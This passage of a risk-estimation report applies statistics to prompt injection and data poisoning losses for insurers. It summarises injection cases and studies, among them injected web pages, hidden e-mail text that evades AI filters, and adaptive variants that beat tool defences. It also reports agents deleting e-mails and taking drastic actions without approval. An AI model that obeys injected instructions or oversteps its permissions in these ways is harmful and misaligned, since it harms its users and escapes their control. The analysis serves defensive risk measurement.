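A company with no losses in 500 system-years can therefore rule out rates above about 3 / 500 = 0.006 per system-year. Ali and Hicks (2026) report a real count of zero in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*. They asked British regulators how many serious disruptions the operators of essential services had reported in 2024, as the law requires. The energy sector had reported none, which is compatible with an expected number of up to 3 reports a year. This limit applies only to reports, so if operators reported one serious disruption in ten, the limit for disruptions would be 30 a year.

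### When one flaw has many victims

Ali and Hicks also found seven cybersecurity reports from Scottish health boards, but these had only three separate causes, because five of them concerned a single breach at a text-message supplier, SMS-Teknik.

Treating the seven reports as independent events gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 14.4 for the expected number of reports. It is safer to calculate the interval for the three causes, 0.62 to 8.8, and multiply it by the average of 7/3 reports per cause, which gives 1.4 to 20. Even this interval is too narrow, because three causes are far too few to show how many organisations a typical breach affects.

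Clustering of this kind makes counts more variable than the Poisson distribution allows. In a Poisson distribution the variance, a measure of spread, equals the mean. *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) examines monthly or similar series of four types of US data breach, and in each of them the variance is much larger than the mean. A common remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, s, for the degree of clustering:

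variance = μ + μ² / s

A smaller s means stronger clustering, and as s grows very large, the distribution becomes a Poisson. Lambros and Wilson chose the negative binomial for their ranking of AI risks because incident counts vary more than a Poisson model allows.

The table compares the two distributions for an insurer that expects 2 losses a year among its customers. The value s = 0.5 is made up.

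| Losses in a year | Poisson | Negative binomial, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 45% |
| 1 to 4 | 81% | 41% |
| 5 to 9 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 or more | 0.005% | 3.7% |

Both models have the same average, but under the negative binomial the insurer has many more quiet years and, about once in 27 years, a year with at least ten losses. An insurer using the Poisson model would expect such a year about once in 21,000 years and would probably hold too little money in reserve.

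A year without losses is also much weaker evidence of a low rate when losses cluster. With s at 0.5, the upper limit after one such year is about 200 expected losses, compared with 3 if losses don't cluster. With milder clustering, at s = 1, it is 19. This matters most for data poisoning, because a single case with thousands of victims could follow many years with none. An analyst with only two or three incidents can't estimate s from them, and has to either borrow a value from a better-documented risk, such as data breaches, or try several values.

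### Adding earlier knowledge

An analyst who has few cases may still know something about the rate from elsewhere. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before the new data arrive, and then updates it. For Poisson counts the gamma distribution is a convenient prior because its two parameters, a and b, work like earlier data: a past events in b system-years. After x new events in E system-years, the analyst simply adds them:

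updated rate = (a + x) / (b + E)

As an example with made-up inputs, suppose an insurer believes that e-mail assistants cause about 0.02 losses per system-year, and gives this belief the same weight as a record of 1 loss in 50 system-years. A new customer has run 10 assistants for a year and had 1 loss. The updated rate is (1 + 1) / (50 + 10) = 0.033 losses per system-year.

| Based on | Losses per system-year | 95% interval |
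|---|---|---|
| The insurer's prior | 0.02 | 0.0005 to 0.074 |
| The customer's record alone | 0.1 | 0.0025 to 0.56 |
| Both together | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.093 |

The customer's single loss raises the estimate, but not all the way to 0.1, because one loss in ten system-years could easily be bad luck. With 100 losses in 1,000 system-years, the estimate would be 101 / 1,050 = 0.096, and the prior would hardly matter.

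With only one loss, though, the prior matters a lot. A competitor whose prior was equivalent to 1 loss in 500 system-years would get 2 / 510 = 0.004 from the same record, about an eighth of the first insurer's figure. Both calculations are correct, so each insurer should explain whether its prior came from similar products, past claims or expert judgement.

### Why more reports don't reveal the true rate

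The intervals above cover only recorded events. An insurer also wants to know about losses that were never recorded, and more data of the same kind do not help estimate those.

*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) describes the problem of estimating a true rate from recorded events. If the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each event independently has a probability p of being recorded, then the recorded number follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ × p. The distribution of recorded counts depends only on this product, so the counts alone can't be used to estimate λ and p separately.

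If a database gains about 10 prompt injection losses a year, there might be 20 losses a year with half of them recorded, or 1,000 with 1% recorded. Both explanations predict a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, so each possible count has the same probability under both. After ten years and 100 records, an analyst would know that the mean is probably between 8.1 and 12.2 recorded losses a year, but the counts would still provide no evidence for choosing between 20 and 1,000 actual losses a year.

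A vague prior can't solve this. Bradshaw and Blei cite an earlier result by Moreno and Girón, who gave every reporting probability from 0 to 1 equal weight and used a standard uninformative prior for the rate. The expected number of true events was infinite, because such a prior leaves some weight on reporting probabilities very close to zero, and the closer the probability is to zero, the more unrecorded events there are likely to be for each recorded one.

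Bradshaw and Blei therefore used information from outside the reports. US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported to them, and the total rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018 while the number of students barely changed. Either assaults had become more common or students had become more willing to report them. Bradshaw and Blei set informative priors using a national survey that covers crimes whether or not the victims went to the police. Their results suggest that the reporting rate rose for the college population as a whole.

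That conclusion depends on the survey's accuracy. Its estimates for people aged 18 to 20 rose from 1.2 assaults per 1,000 in 2014 to 10.1 in 2018, and the 2014 estimate came from very few cases or had a very large margin of error. No comparable survey appears to exist for prompt injection or data poisoning. However, even one reliable figure could help considerably. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) lists a national reporting rate among the kinds of outside information that can make such a model work.

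### A 5,000-fold range from two cases

Suppose a database lists 2 losses from prompt injection in a year. The analyst thinks that between 10,000 and 1,000,000 systems were in use for the whole year, and that the reporting probability is between 1% and 50%. These inputs are made up, but neither range is unreasonable given how little anyone knows about AI use and unreported losses. Rearranging the earlier formula for recorded events gives

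rate = recorded events / (exposure × reporting probability)

| | 1% of losses recorded | 50% of losses recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 system-years | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 system-years | 0.0002 | 0.000004 |

The highest estimate is 5,000 times the lowest. A firm with 50 systems would expect one loss a year at the top of the range and one every 5,000 years at the bottom.

Allowing for chance widens the range further. Replacing the 2 events with the limits of their interval, 0.24 and 7.2, gives a range of about 0.0000005 to 0.072, or roughly 150,000-fold. That range assumes the worst case for all three inputs at once, which is unlikely. If each input's range covers 95% of the possibilities and their errors are independent, some of the errors will cancel out, and the combined 95% range is about 1,000-fold. Both ranges are far wider than the 100-fold limit in *A pragmatic classification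 framework for AI incident monitoring*.

An exact figure for exposure would narrow the 5,000-fold range to 50-fold, and an exact reporting probability would narrow it to 100-fold. Finding more cases in the same newspapers would leave it unchanged.

### Auditing a sample

The most direct way to estimate the reporting probability is to audit a small group of organisations for every loss they had, then check how many of those losses are in the public record. The group should be a random sample, because organisations that volunteer for an audit may also be more open about their losses.

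Small counts make audits imprecise too. Suppose, in another made-up example, that auditors find 20 losses and only 1 of them is in the database. The estimated reporting probability is 5%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. If 10 out of 200 losses were in the database, the interval would run from 2.4% to 9%. At an expected rate of one loss per 50 system-years, auditors would need about 10,000 system-years of records to find 200 losses.

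Insurance claims can take the place of an audit, because a company that hides a loss from the public usually still wants its insurer to pay. In *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*, Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022) used more than 30,000 US cyber insurance policies to calculate the number of claims per policy-year for companies of each size. They did a similar calculation with more than 100,000 publicly reported incidents and divided the first frequency by the second. They estimate that public databases contain about 3% of all cyber incidents.

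Nearly all incidents at large companies became public, but the researchers estimated that the smallest companies had around 100 incidents for each public one. The overall share is so low because most companies are small. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, was also more under-reported than hacking that exposed data. The researchers think this is because US laws require companies to disclose many data breaches but did not require the same for ransomware.

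The 3% is a rough figure. Sangari and colleagues warn that their list of companies contains many more tiny businesses than the US census does, which may exaggerate under-reporting among the smallest. Losses below the deductible never became claims, which makes under-reporting look smaller than it is. The published formula for the public data also divides incidents by companies rather than by company-years, although the incidents cover decades. Unless the researchers adjusted for this elsewhere, the true share would be lower than 3%.

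A seven-month FBI operation against Hive, a ransomware gang, incidentally provided another kind of audit. The FBI got inside Hive's systems and could see whom it had attacked. According to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*, only about 20% of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) reports that most of Hive's victims were US schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, so the figure may not hold for ordinary companies.

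An attacker's private records are better evidence than its public claims. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* describes how another gang, LockBit, filled a new website with old victims and took credit for attacks that used other groups' software. An analyst who relied on that website would have counted too many victims and underestimated the probability that an attack is reported. The same caution applies to Intersec (2026), a trade magazine, which attributes 99 officially reported attacks in 2025 and at least 1,016 unreported ones to the gang Qilin. Those counts would put the reported share at no more than 9%, but the figure depends on how the author found the unreported attacks.

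### Why these figures may not fit AI

The estimates of 3%, 9% and 20% measure different things. The 3% is the chance that an incident enters a public database, and the 20% is the chance that a victim tells the police. An analyst with a count from the AI Incident Database would need an estimate closer in kind to the 3%.

Even that figure comes from attacks that are hard to miss, such as ransomware, whereas poisonings and prompt injections are easier to overlook. Suppose a company notices half of its prompt injections and traces 60% of those to the AI system, as in the earlier made-up example. If it discloses them as often as other companies disclose conventional attacks, the 3% would fall to about 0.9%.

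There are also reasons to expect a higher share. AI failures are still new, so journalists may report an AI incident that they would ignore if ordinary software had caused it. Early users of AI agents may also be larger than the average company, and large companies' incidents are much more likely to become public. These studies apply even less well to drift, because it involves no attack for an insurer or the police to find.

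If 3% of losses are reported, 2 recorded losses imply about 67 true losses, with a 95% interval of 8 to 240 from chance alone. If both victims were very large companies whose losses always become public, the best estimate for such companies would be 2 losses. An insurer should therefore look for a reporting probability that fits the size of its customers instead of applying 3% to all of them.

### Mandatory registers

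A register that organisations must report to should come closer to a full count, but it can still miss many incidents. Ali and Hicks found 30 cybersecurity reports in the UK data for 2024, while the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, counted 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks conclude that the register may miss around two thirds of such incidents.

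The ratio 30 / 89, or 34%, is not a reporting probability. The centre also deals with organisations outside the essential services that the law covers, and each regulator sets its own threshold for reporting. The two periods overlap by only eight months. One incident can also produce several reports, as in the SMS-Teknik case. Eight of the 30 reports came from Northern Ireland, where the government told the researchers that none of the eight was a direct attack on the reporting organisation.

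Ali and Hicks had to send 22 freedom-of-information requests to collect these numbers, and some regulators refused to disclose the type of attack. A register of AI incidents with the same restrictions might supply a total but no figure for prompt injection. New reporting laws may also have caused jumps in the number of recorded US data breaches, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023).

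### Borrowing strength from similar risks

When each group has too few cases for a useful estimate, an analyst can estimate the groups together, so that each group's estimate also uses data from the others. In a made-up example, five industries each have 100 system-years of exposure and had 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 losses. The average is 10 / 500 = 0.02 losses per system-year, so the analyst might give each industry a gamma prior worth 2 losses in 100 system-years. The estimate for an industry with no losses then rises from 0 to 2 / 200 = 0.01, and the estimate for the industry with 7 losses falls from 0.07 to 9 / 200 = 0.045.

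Both changes are sensible if the industries use similar assistants and face similar attackers. If the fifth industry is a special target, such as banking, the method makes it look safer than it is. Pooling prompt injection with drift would not make sense, because they have different causes and a high rate of one is no evidence about the other.

Borrowing information across groups can't separate the true rate from the reporting probability if every group is missing the same unknown share of cases. It becomes more useful once someone has audited at least one group. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) describes a model in which the reported share varies with measurable characteristics. For AI incidents, these might include a company's size or whether a law requires it to report. An audit of large banks could then inform the estimate for large insurers,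 though it would be of little use for small shops.

### Estimating missing cases from overlap

The overlap between two lists can show how many cases neither of them has. Suppose one list has 40 prompt injection losses, another has 60, and 20 losses appear in both. The second list has found 20 of the 40 cases on the first, which is half. If it has also found half of all cases, its 60 must be half of the total:

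total = 40 × 60 / 20 = 120

The two lists contain 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 different losses, which leaves 40 of the estimated 120 on neither list. Ecologists developed this method, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to count animals. They catch and mark some, then check how many of a second catch have marks.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies a more advanced version of the method to deaths in Gaza, gives four assumptions behind the classic one. No cases enter or leave the population between the two counts, every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list, the lists are independent, and cases are matched across the lists without mistakes. If the analyst failed to match 10 of the 20 shared losses because the lists described them differently, the estimate would double to 240.

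Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for AI incidents, because the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both rely mainly on the press, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes. A loss that never makes the news will almost certainly be missing from both.

Suppose there were 1,000 losses and the press covered 120 of them. One list picks up a third of the covered losses and the other independently picks up half. The lists would have 40 and 60 cases, with about 20 in common, and the formula would again give 120. The analyst would have estimated only the number of losses in the news and missed the other 880.

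Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, show how to allow for this. They measure the dependence between two lists with an odds ratio. It is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. In this example 20 losses are only on the first list, 40 are only on the second and 20 are on both, so

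losses on neither list = odds ratio × 20 × 40 / 20 = odds ratio × 40

| Odds ratio | Losses on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 (independent) | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 200 |
| 10 | 400 | 480 |
| 23 | 920 | 1,000 |

The last row is the case where the press covered 120 of 1,000 losses. The odds ratio can't be estimated from two lists alone, so Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a credible range for it and reporting the resulting range of totals. An analyst who thought the odds ratio was between 1 and 10 would report 120 to 480 losses, with the range widened to allow for chance.

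Lists can be dependent even when they don't share sources. Sun and colleagues give the example of cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital records, both of which tend to include the more severe cases. Large AI losses are similarly more likely to reach every list. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that databases based on media coverage contain too many cases from large, English-speaking companies, so two such databases will tend to miss the same small or foreign ones. Lists that cover different regions can have the opposite problem. They share few cases, so the formula gives a total that is too high.

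With a third list, an analyst can allow for dependence between each pair of lists, but must assume that there is no additional interaction among all three (*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, 2024). A third database that relied on the same news would add little. An insurer's claims and a press-based database would make a much better pair, because a company must report a loss to its insurer to be paid for it, whether or not a journalist hears of it.

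### When more cases start to help

For the 2 recorded losses, suppose vendors' records show exactly 100,000 system-years of exposure and the larger of the two invented audits gives a reporting probability between 2.4% and 9%. The estimates would then run from 2 / (100,000 × 0.09) = 0.0002 to 2 / (100,000 × 0.024) = 0.0008 losses per system-year, a fourfold range instead of a 5,000-fold one.

Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from having only two recorded losses. Including chance variation in that count, the combined range would be about 40-fold, below the 100-fold limit. With 20 recorded losses and the same exposure and audit, the range would shrink to about fivefold.

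## Prompt injection: many demonstrations, few recorded victims

Researchers have shown many times that prompt injection works on real products, but the public record contains very few victims. Wang and colleagues' catalogue of AI agent incidents includes 76 demonstrations of prompt injection and only 2 cases that harmed someone outside a test.

### Building the catalogue

Wang and colleagues included an event if an AI agent took an action through a tool, the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and someone first reported it between January 2025 and October 2026. They used AI agents to search the web in six rounds. The last five rounds used fixed queries, so other researchers can repeat them. After merging duplicates, they had 253 incidents.

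Another AI agent compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem or a researcher's disclosure. It confirmed 168 records as they stood and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

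The researchers then kept only verified incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, agents with malicious owners, and cases that nobody could reproduce without training a model. That left 199 incidents, 29 of which are documented only in news stories.

| Type of evidence | Incidents | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that researchers demonstrated on a shipped product | 89 | 76 |
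| Harm in the wild | 72 | 2 |
| Vendor's evaluation (28) or attack campaign in a threat report (10) | 38 | 4 |

Of the 82 injections in the catalogue, 4 remain in the last row. All 4 are probably attack campaigns, because the catalogue lists no injections in vendors' evaluation environments.

Of the 72 cases with real harm, 62 had no attacker. In one of those 62, an assistant lost track of its user's instruction to only suggest deletions and deleted more than 200 e-mails. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23 cases), and taking a drastic step without the approval a human would have needed (21).

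The article doesn't name the two harmful injections. The attack on Cline and the Morse code message to a trading bot, both in the AI Incident Database, would fit.

### A recorded rate from two cases

The catalogue covers 22 months (1.83 years), so two cases work out to 1.1 a year. Dividing the 95% interval for two events, 0.24 to 7.2, by 1.83 gives 0.13 to 3.9 recorded losses a year worldwide.

This range accounts for chance but not for labelling errors. Two language models labelled the root cause of each incident, and a third chose the label when they disagreed. One of the researchers checked 30 random incidents and agreed with every label. But when a model relabelled the 72 harmful cases without seeing the first labels, it chose the same root cause in only 55 of them. Because the count is only 2, a few changed labels could double the rate.

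The table shows how much the definition matters.

| Cases counted | Number | Recorded worldwide per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases labelled as prompt injection | 2 | 0.13 to 3.9 |
| The same, plus the 4 other injections if all had victims | 6 | 1.2 to 7.1 |
| All harmful cases with an attacker | 10 | 2.6 to 10 |

The last row is too broad, because some attackers may have used a malicious tool that the user had installed, not prompt injection. The two are hard to separate, though, because a malicious tool's description can contain instructions, and a model that obeys them has arguably suffered a prompt injection.

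These figures cover only published incidents that a web search could find, so none of them is the true rate. They are also not rates for a single organisation, because the catalogue doesn't measure how many organisations use agents. If we assume, purely for illustration, that 1,000,000 do, 1.1 losses a year would mean about one loss per organisation every 900,000 years. Insurers should not rely on that figure, because it leaves out unpublished losses and depends on an invented number of organisations.

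### Why the record might contain so few victims

There are 76 demonstrations and only 2 victims partly because researchers get credit for publishing a demonstration, while a victim gains little from describing a loss. The registry by Kumar and colleagues has a similar split, with real harm in 92 of its 110 records of attacks in the wild but in almost none of its records from researchers. Publication habits explain the many demonstrations, but the small number of victims needs a separate explanation.

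There may be few recorded victims because defences work. Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve published injection attacks on shipped products and ran them against five current models. The attacks caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The injected text had reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the models often received the instructions without carrying them out. This explains a low count in late 2026 better than one in early 2025, when models were weaker. In a later round, 5 of 8 rebuilt attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini. This explanation would be more likely if company logs showed many injected messages but hardly any that models obeyed, especially if the few losses fell on companies with old models.

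Attackers may also have easier ways to make money. Paubox, a company that sells secure e-mail, cites Microsoft's figure of 8.3 billion phishing e-mails detected in the first quarter of 2026. Criminals who can deceive employees directly have little need to attack their AI assistants. Google similarly argues that injection used to gain attackers little for their effort, because it was difficult and the AI systems they took over often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. To test this, researchers could set up unprotected decoy assistants and count the serious attacks they receive. If there were very few, defences could not be the reason for the low count.

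Victims may not notice an injection. Of the 76 demonstrated injections, 44 disclosed data, which is easy to miss because the original stays where it was. The harm recorded in the wild is much more visible, with 32 of the 72 cases involving lost data and only 10 involving disclosed data. Tracing a leak to an injection also requires a record of what the agent read. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding agent incidents and that information such as users' prompts would help. The best evidence for this explanation would be an audit of old logs that found injected instructions agents had obeyed without anyone noticing.

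Companies' silence about attacks is a weaker explanation, at least by itself. The 62 accidents became public even though an accident usually embarrasses a company more than an attack does. But many accidents become known because an angry user posts about them, while only the company may know about a data theft it discovers. If insurers or data protection authorities had files on many injections that never reached the press, silence would explain much of the gap.

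Finally, the catalogue's definition excludes some losses. Suppose a scam e-mail uses hidden text to get past an AI filter, and an employee then pays a false invoice. The filter only misclassified the e-mail, so the case would probably be recorded as ordinary phishing. Definitions can also change a count greatly. The registry of Kumar and colleagues lists 44 harmful attacks in the wild in which a generative AI agent acted, while Wang and colleagues list 10 harmful cases with an attacker. The registry starts in 2022 and includes misuse by an agent's own user, so many of the 44 are probably not injections.

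The registry also lists a case that matches the Cline attack, but under researchers' disclosures, so an analyst who looked only at attacks in the wild would miss it. Relabelling the 44 cases, and a sample of phishing losses, by method of attack would show how many prompt injections the definitions place under other labels.

### Injected text on the open web

The other way to estimate a rate starts with attempts and works forwards:

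losses per year = injected texts read per year × chance that the model obeys × chance that obeying causes a loss

Researchers have measured the first factor best on public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, for instance in tutorials about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages:

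9,676 / 1,200,000,000 = 8 injected pages per million

These pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, or about one in 87,000. A host is usually a single website, whose owner can put the same text on thousands of pages. Site operators placed about 81% of the injections themselves.

Few of the injections were meant to steal data or run commands. Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected devices and sorted all 15,387 by purpose, sometimes assigning more than one. More than half, 8,894, were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 to expose automated visitors, and 1,521 to promote a product, website or person. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and 157 to make the system run a command. Pages with either of these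 two purposes make up about 1.3% of all the injected pages.

The figure of 8 per million is a lower bound. The search could miss injections that are in other languages, disguised, or shown only to AI agents. The figure also measures how many pages contain injections at one time, not how many new injections appear in a year. Of the pages the researchers could find in an archive from twelve months earlier, 66% already had an injection, so adding up monthly scans would count the same pages repeatedly.

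Google ran a similar search on several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place, and had people review the results. Google found pranks, promotion, attempts to deter AI agents and a small number of attempts to steal data. It did not find significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

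The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year. But Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 2,500 to 3,300 or from 25 to 33, and the smaller rise could easily be chance.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes from its customers' data that attackers are actively using prompt injection. It describes twelve cases, including pages that try to make an agent buy shoes, donate money or delete a database. Attempts to destroy data make up 14.2% of its detections, whereas attempts to run commands made up about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. A security company's data probably contain more malicious websites than a general web archive does, which would explain much of the difference. Unit 42 doesn't publish how many detections it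 made or how many pages it examined, so readers can't calculate a rate from the 14.2%.

Unit 42's main case is a scam advertisement from December 2025 with 24 injections on one page, all meant to get an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. An analyst could count that page as 1 attempt or 24. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked on a real AI advertisement reviewer. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* contains ten more examples from live websites.

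### Injected text in e-mail

The figures for e-mail are much less useful. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. Each link opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request, often to summarise a page, and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it counts as prompt injection here because it changes the assistant's saved notes, not the model's training data.

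All 31 companies were real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft does not report how many e-mails contained links with the 50 prompts, how many people clicked them or how many assistants acted on the prompts. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, puts the number of companies at more than 50, apparently because of a mix-up with the number of prompts.

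Automatic detectors can mislead too. In another investigation, Microsoft (2026) searched e-mail for invisible characters that can hide instructions to an AI system. Detections rose sharply on 9 February 2026, but the messages were ordinary financial phishing that used the same characters to get past filters. Counting these detections as prompt injections would have overstated the number of attacks.

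E-mail security companies do see real injections. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, encounters try to make an AI security tool classify a malicious message as harmless. In one of the company's examples, a fake cloud storage renewal notice contains text that the recipient can't see. The intended victim is still a person, and the injection only helps the scam reach them.

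These searches suggest that few criminals had seriously tried to hijack assistants by early 2026, but they can't rule out unnoticed thefts. An attacker who wants one company's files would send a message to that company, where neither a web archive nor another firm's e-mail filter would detect it.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they found work. They took 100 injections, each from a different page, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of trials and commercial models with undisclosed designs in 0.6%.

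Injections also succeeded more often when the researchers reduced the page to plain text (3.9% of trials) than when the model saw the page's code (1.1%). Plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of attack. They rebuilt 96 of their incidents as 108 simulations, called replications. For nearly every replication, they also built a control version without the suspected cause. Five models ran each version three times, and a program checked each session for harm. The table shows the share of sessions with harm.

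| Model | 43 replications with injected or other untrusted instructions | 48 replications without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 29% |

Harm occurred in at most 1% of control sessions for every model. Accidents caused more harm than injections for all five models, though the two rates were almost equal for DeepSeek.

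The 1.6% is the chance that a model with no tools follows a typical injection from the web when asked for a summary. The 28% is the chance of harm when an agent with tools is exposed to an attack that somebody has already reported as successful or dangerous. Both are conditional on the injected text reaching the model, so neither is the chance that an assistant will suffer a loss this year.

Khodayari and colleagues measured only whether the model obeyed, so an analyst must still multiply their rates by the chance that obeying causes a loss. The rates from Wang and colleagues already include harm, so multiplying them by that chance would count it twice.

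The chance of harm depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do. When a simulated user had to confirm each important action, none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. This requirement can also make an agent less useful, since GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of its 27 tasks under it.

Success rates also go out of date. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes injection as a problem with no one-time fix, because both the products and the attacks keep changing.

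### Why repeated attempts are not independent

In the experiments, repeated tries were not independent draws with the same chance of success. GPT-5.6-luna's 7% attack success rate therefore doesn't mean that an attacker who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.93^10 = 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

Wang and colleagues ran 15 of their replications 30 more times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Most of the 15 were not injections. Five never caused harm, seven caused it in at least 90% of sessions, and three fell in between. A particular trick therefore tends to work nearly always or not at all. If 7% of injections always worked and the rest never did, sending the same one ten times would still have only a 7% chance of succeeding.

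The same pattern makes small samples less reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions. If the sessions were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm would be 3 / 138, or about 2%. But they came from only 43 replications, and treating each replication as a single test raises the limit to 3 / 43, or about 7%.

A determined attacker changes the wording or the route after a failure, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by writing adaptive variants, which achieve the same result in a form the defence doesn't recognise. Against checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of permitted actions, harm rose from 2% to 10% of sessions for GPT-5.6-luna and from 3% to 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison is rough, because only 25 of the 62 defended replications had an adaptive variant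 and not all of them were injections.

Defences that track where data came from worked better. Three of the five models caused no harm even against the adaptive variants, and the other two caused harm in 3 of 24 sessions.

Attempts on different companies are also not independent, because wording that works on one assistant will probably work on others with the same model and settings.

### A worked example

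Suppose an e-mail assistant reads 100,000 messages from outsiders a year, and 1 in 10,000 contains an injection aimed at it. The model obeys 2% of these, and a quarter of the obeyed instructions cause a loss. All of these inputs are made up. The expected number of losses is

100,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.05 a year

or one every 20 years. The next table replaces each input with a low and a high value, also made up.

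| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected messages read per year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that the model obeys | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that obeying causes a loss | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Losses per year | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 20 |

The highest result is 200,000 times the lowest. As in the earlier example, the errors would partly cancel if they were independent, but the combined range would still be about 1,300-fold, far above the 100-fold limit for a usable estimate.

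Even if the firm knew that its model followed exactly 2% of injections, the full range would still be 2,000-fold, because nobody has measured how many injected messages a typical inbox receives.

### What the evidence supports for each type of deployment

Web browsing is the only use of AI for which the number of injections per page has been measured. An agent that read a hypothetical 1,000,000 random web pages a year would find injections on about 8 of them. If it obeyed 0.6% of them, like the commercial models in the summarising test, it would obey 0.05 injections a year, or one every 20 years. Only about 1.3% of the injected pages tried to steal data or run a command, so the agent would obey one of those roughly every 1,500 years. A small model that reads plain text obeyed 8% of injections, so an agent using it would obey one of those about every 120 years.

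These are background rates for an agent that browses the web at random. Real agents visit shops, forums and job sites, and an attacker can plant text where a particular agent is likely to look. The calculation also assumes that models obey dangerous instructions as readily as silly ones. An analyst can use the calculation to show that random browsing is a minor source of loss, but not to estimate the risk of a targeted attack.

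| Deployment | What researchers have measured | Yearly loss rate the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that browses the open web | At least 8 injected pages per million, and how often models obey them | A rough background rate for random pages, and none for targeted attacks |
| Assistant that reads e-mail from outsiders | 50 prompts from 31 companies, without the number of messages | None |
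| Coding agent that reads public text | 27 of the 82 injections in the catalogue, without a measure of use | None |
| Agent that can make payments | 4 of the 82 injections, without a measure of use | None |
| Assistant that reads only files written by staff | Nothing | None, though it has little exposure to indirect injection |

Most of the 82 injections are demonstrations, and researchers may test coding agents more often because they are widely used and easy to obtain. The 27 injections against coding agents therefore don't show that these agents are the most dangerous.

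An organisation can estimate an upper limit on how often its assistant obeys injected instructions if it logs what the assistant reads and does. If reviewers checked 1,000,000 outside messages and found no obeyed injection, the 95% upper limit would be 3 per million messages, or 0.3 a year for an assistant that reads 100,000 messages a year. The limit holds only if the reviewers would have recognised an obeyed injection, and only until an attacker finds wording that works.

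## Data poisoning: estimating a rate when almost nothing is observed

A company's logs are much less likely to reveal poisoning than to reveal that its assistant obeyed an injected instruction, because the tampering happens before the model is in use and often at another company. Lambros and Wilson could not even rank poisoning from incident data, so an analyst has to rely on a few cases, some experiments and audits that find no poisoning.

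### Four events that reports merge

A poisoning that ends in a loss goes through four steps:

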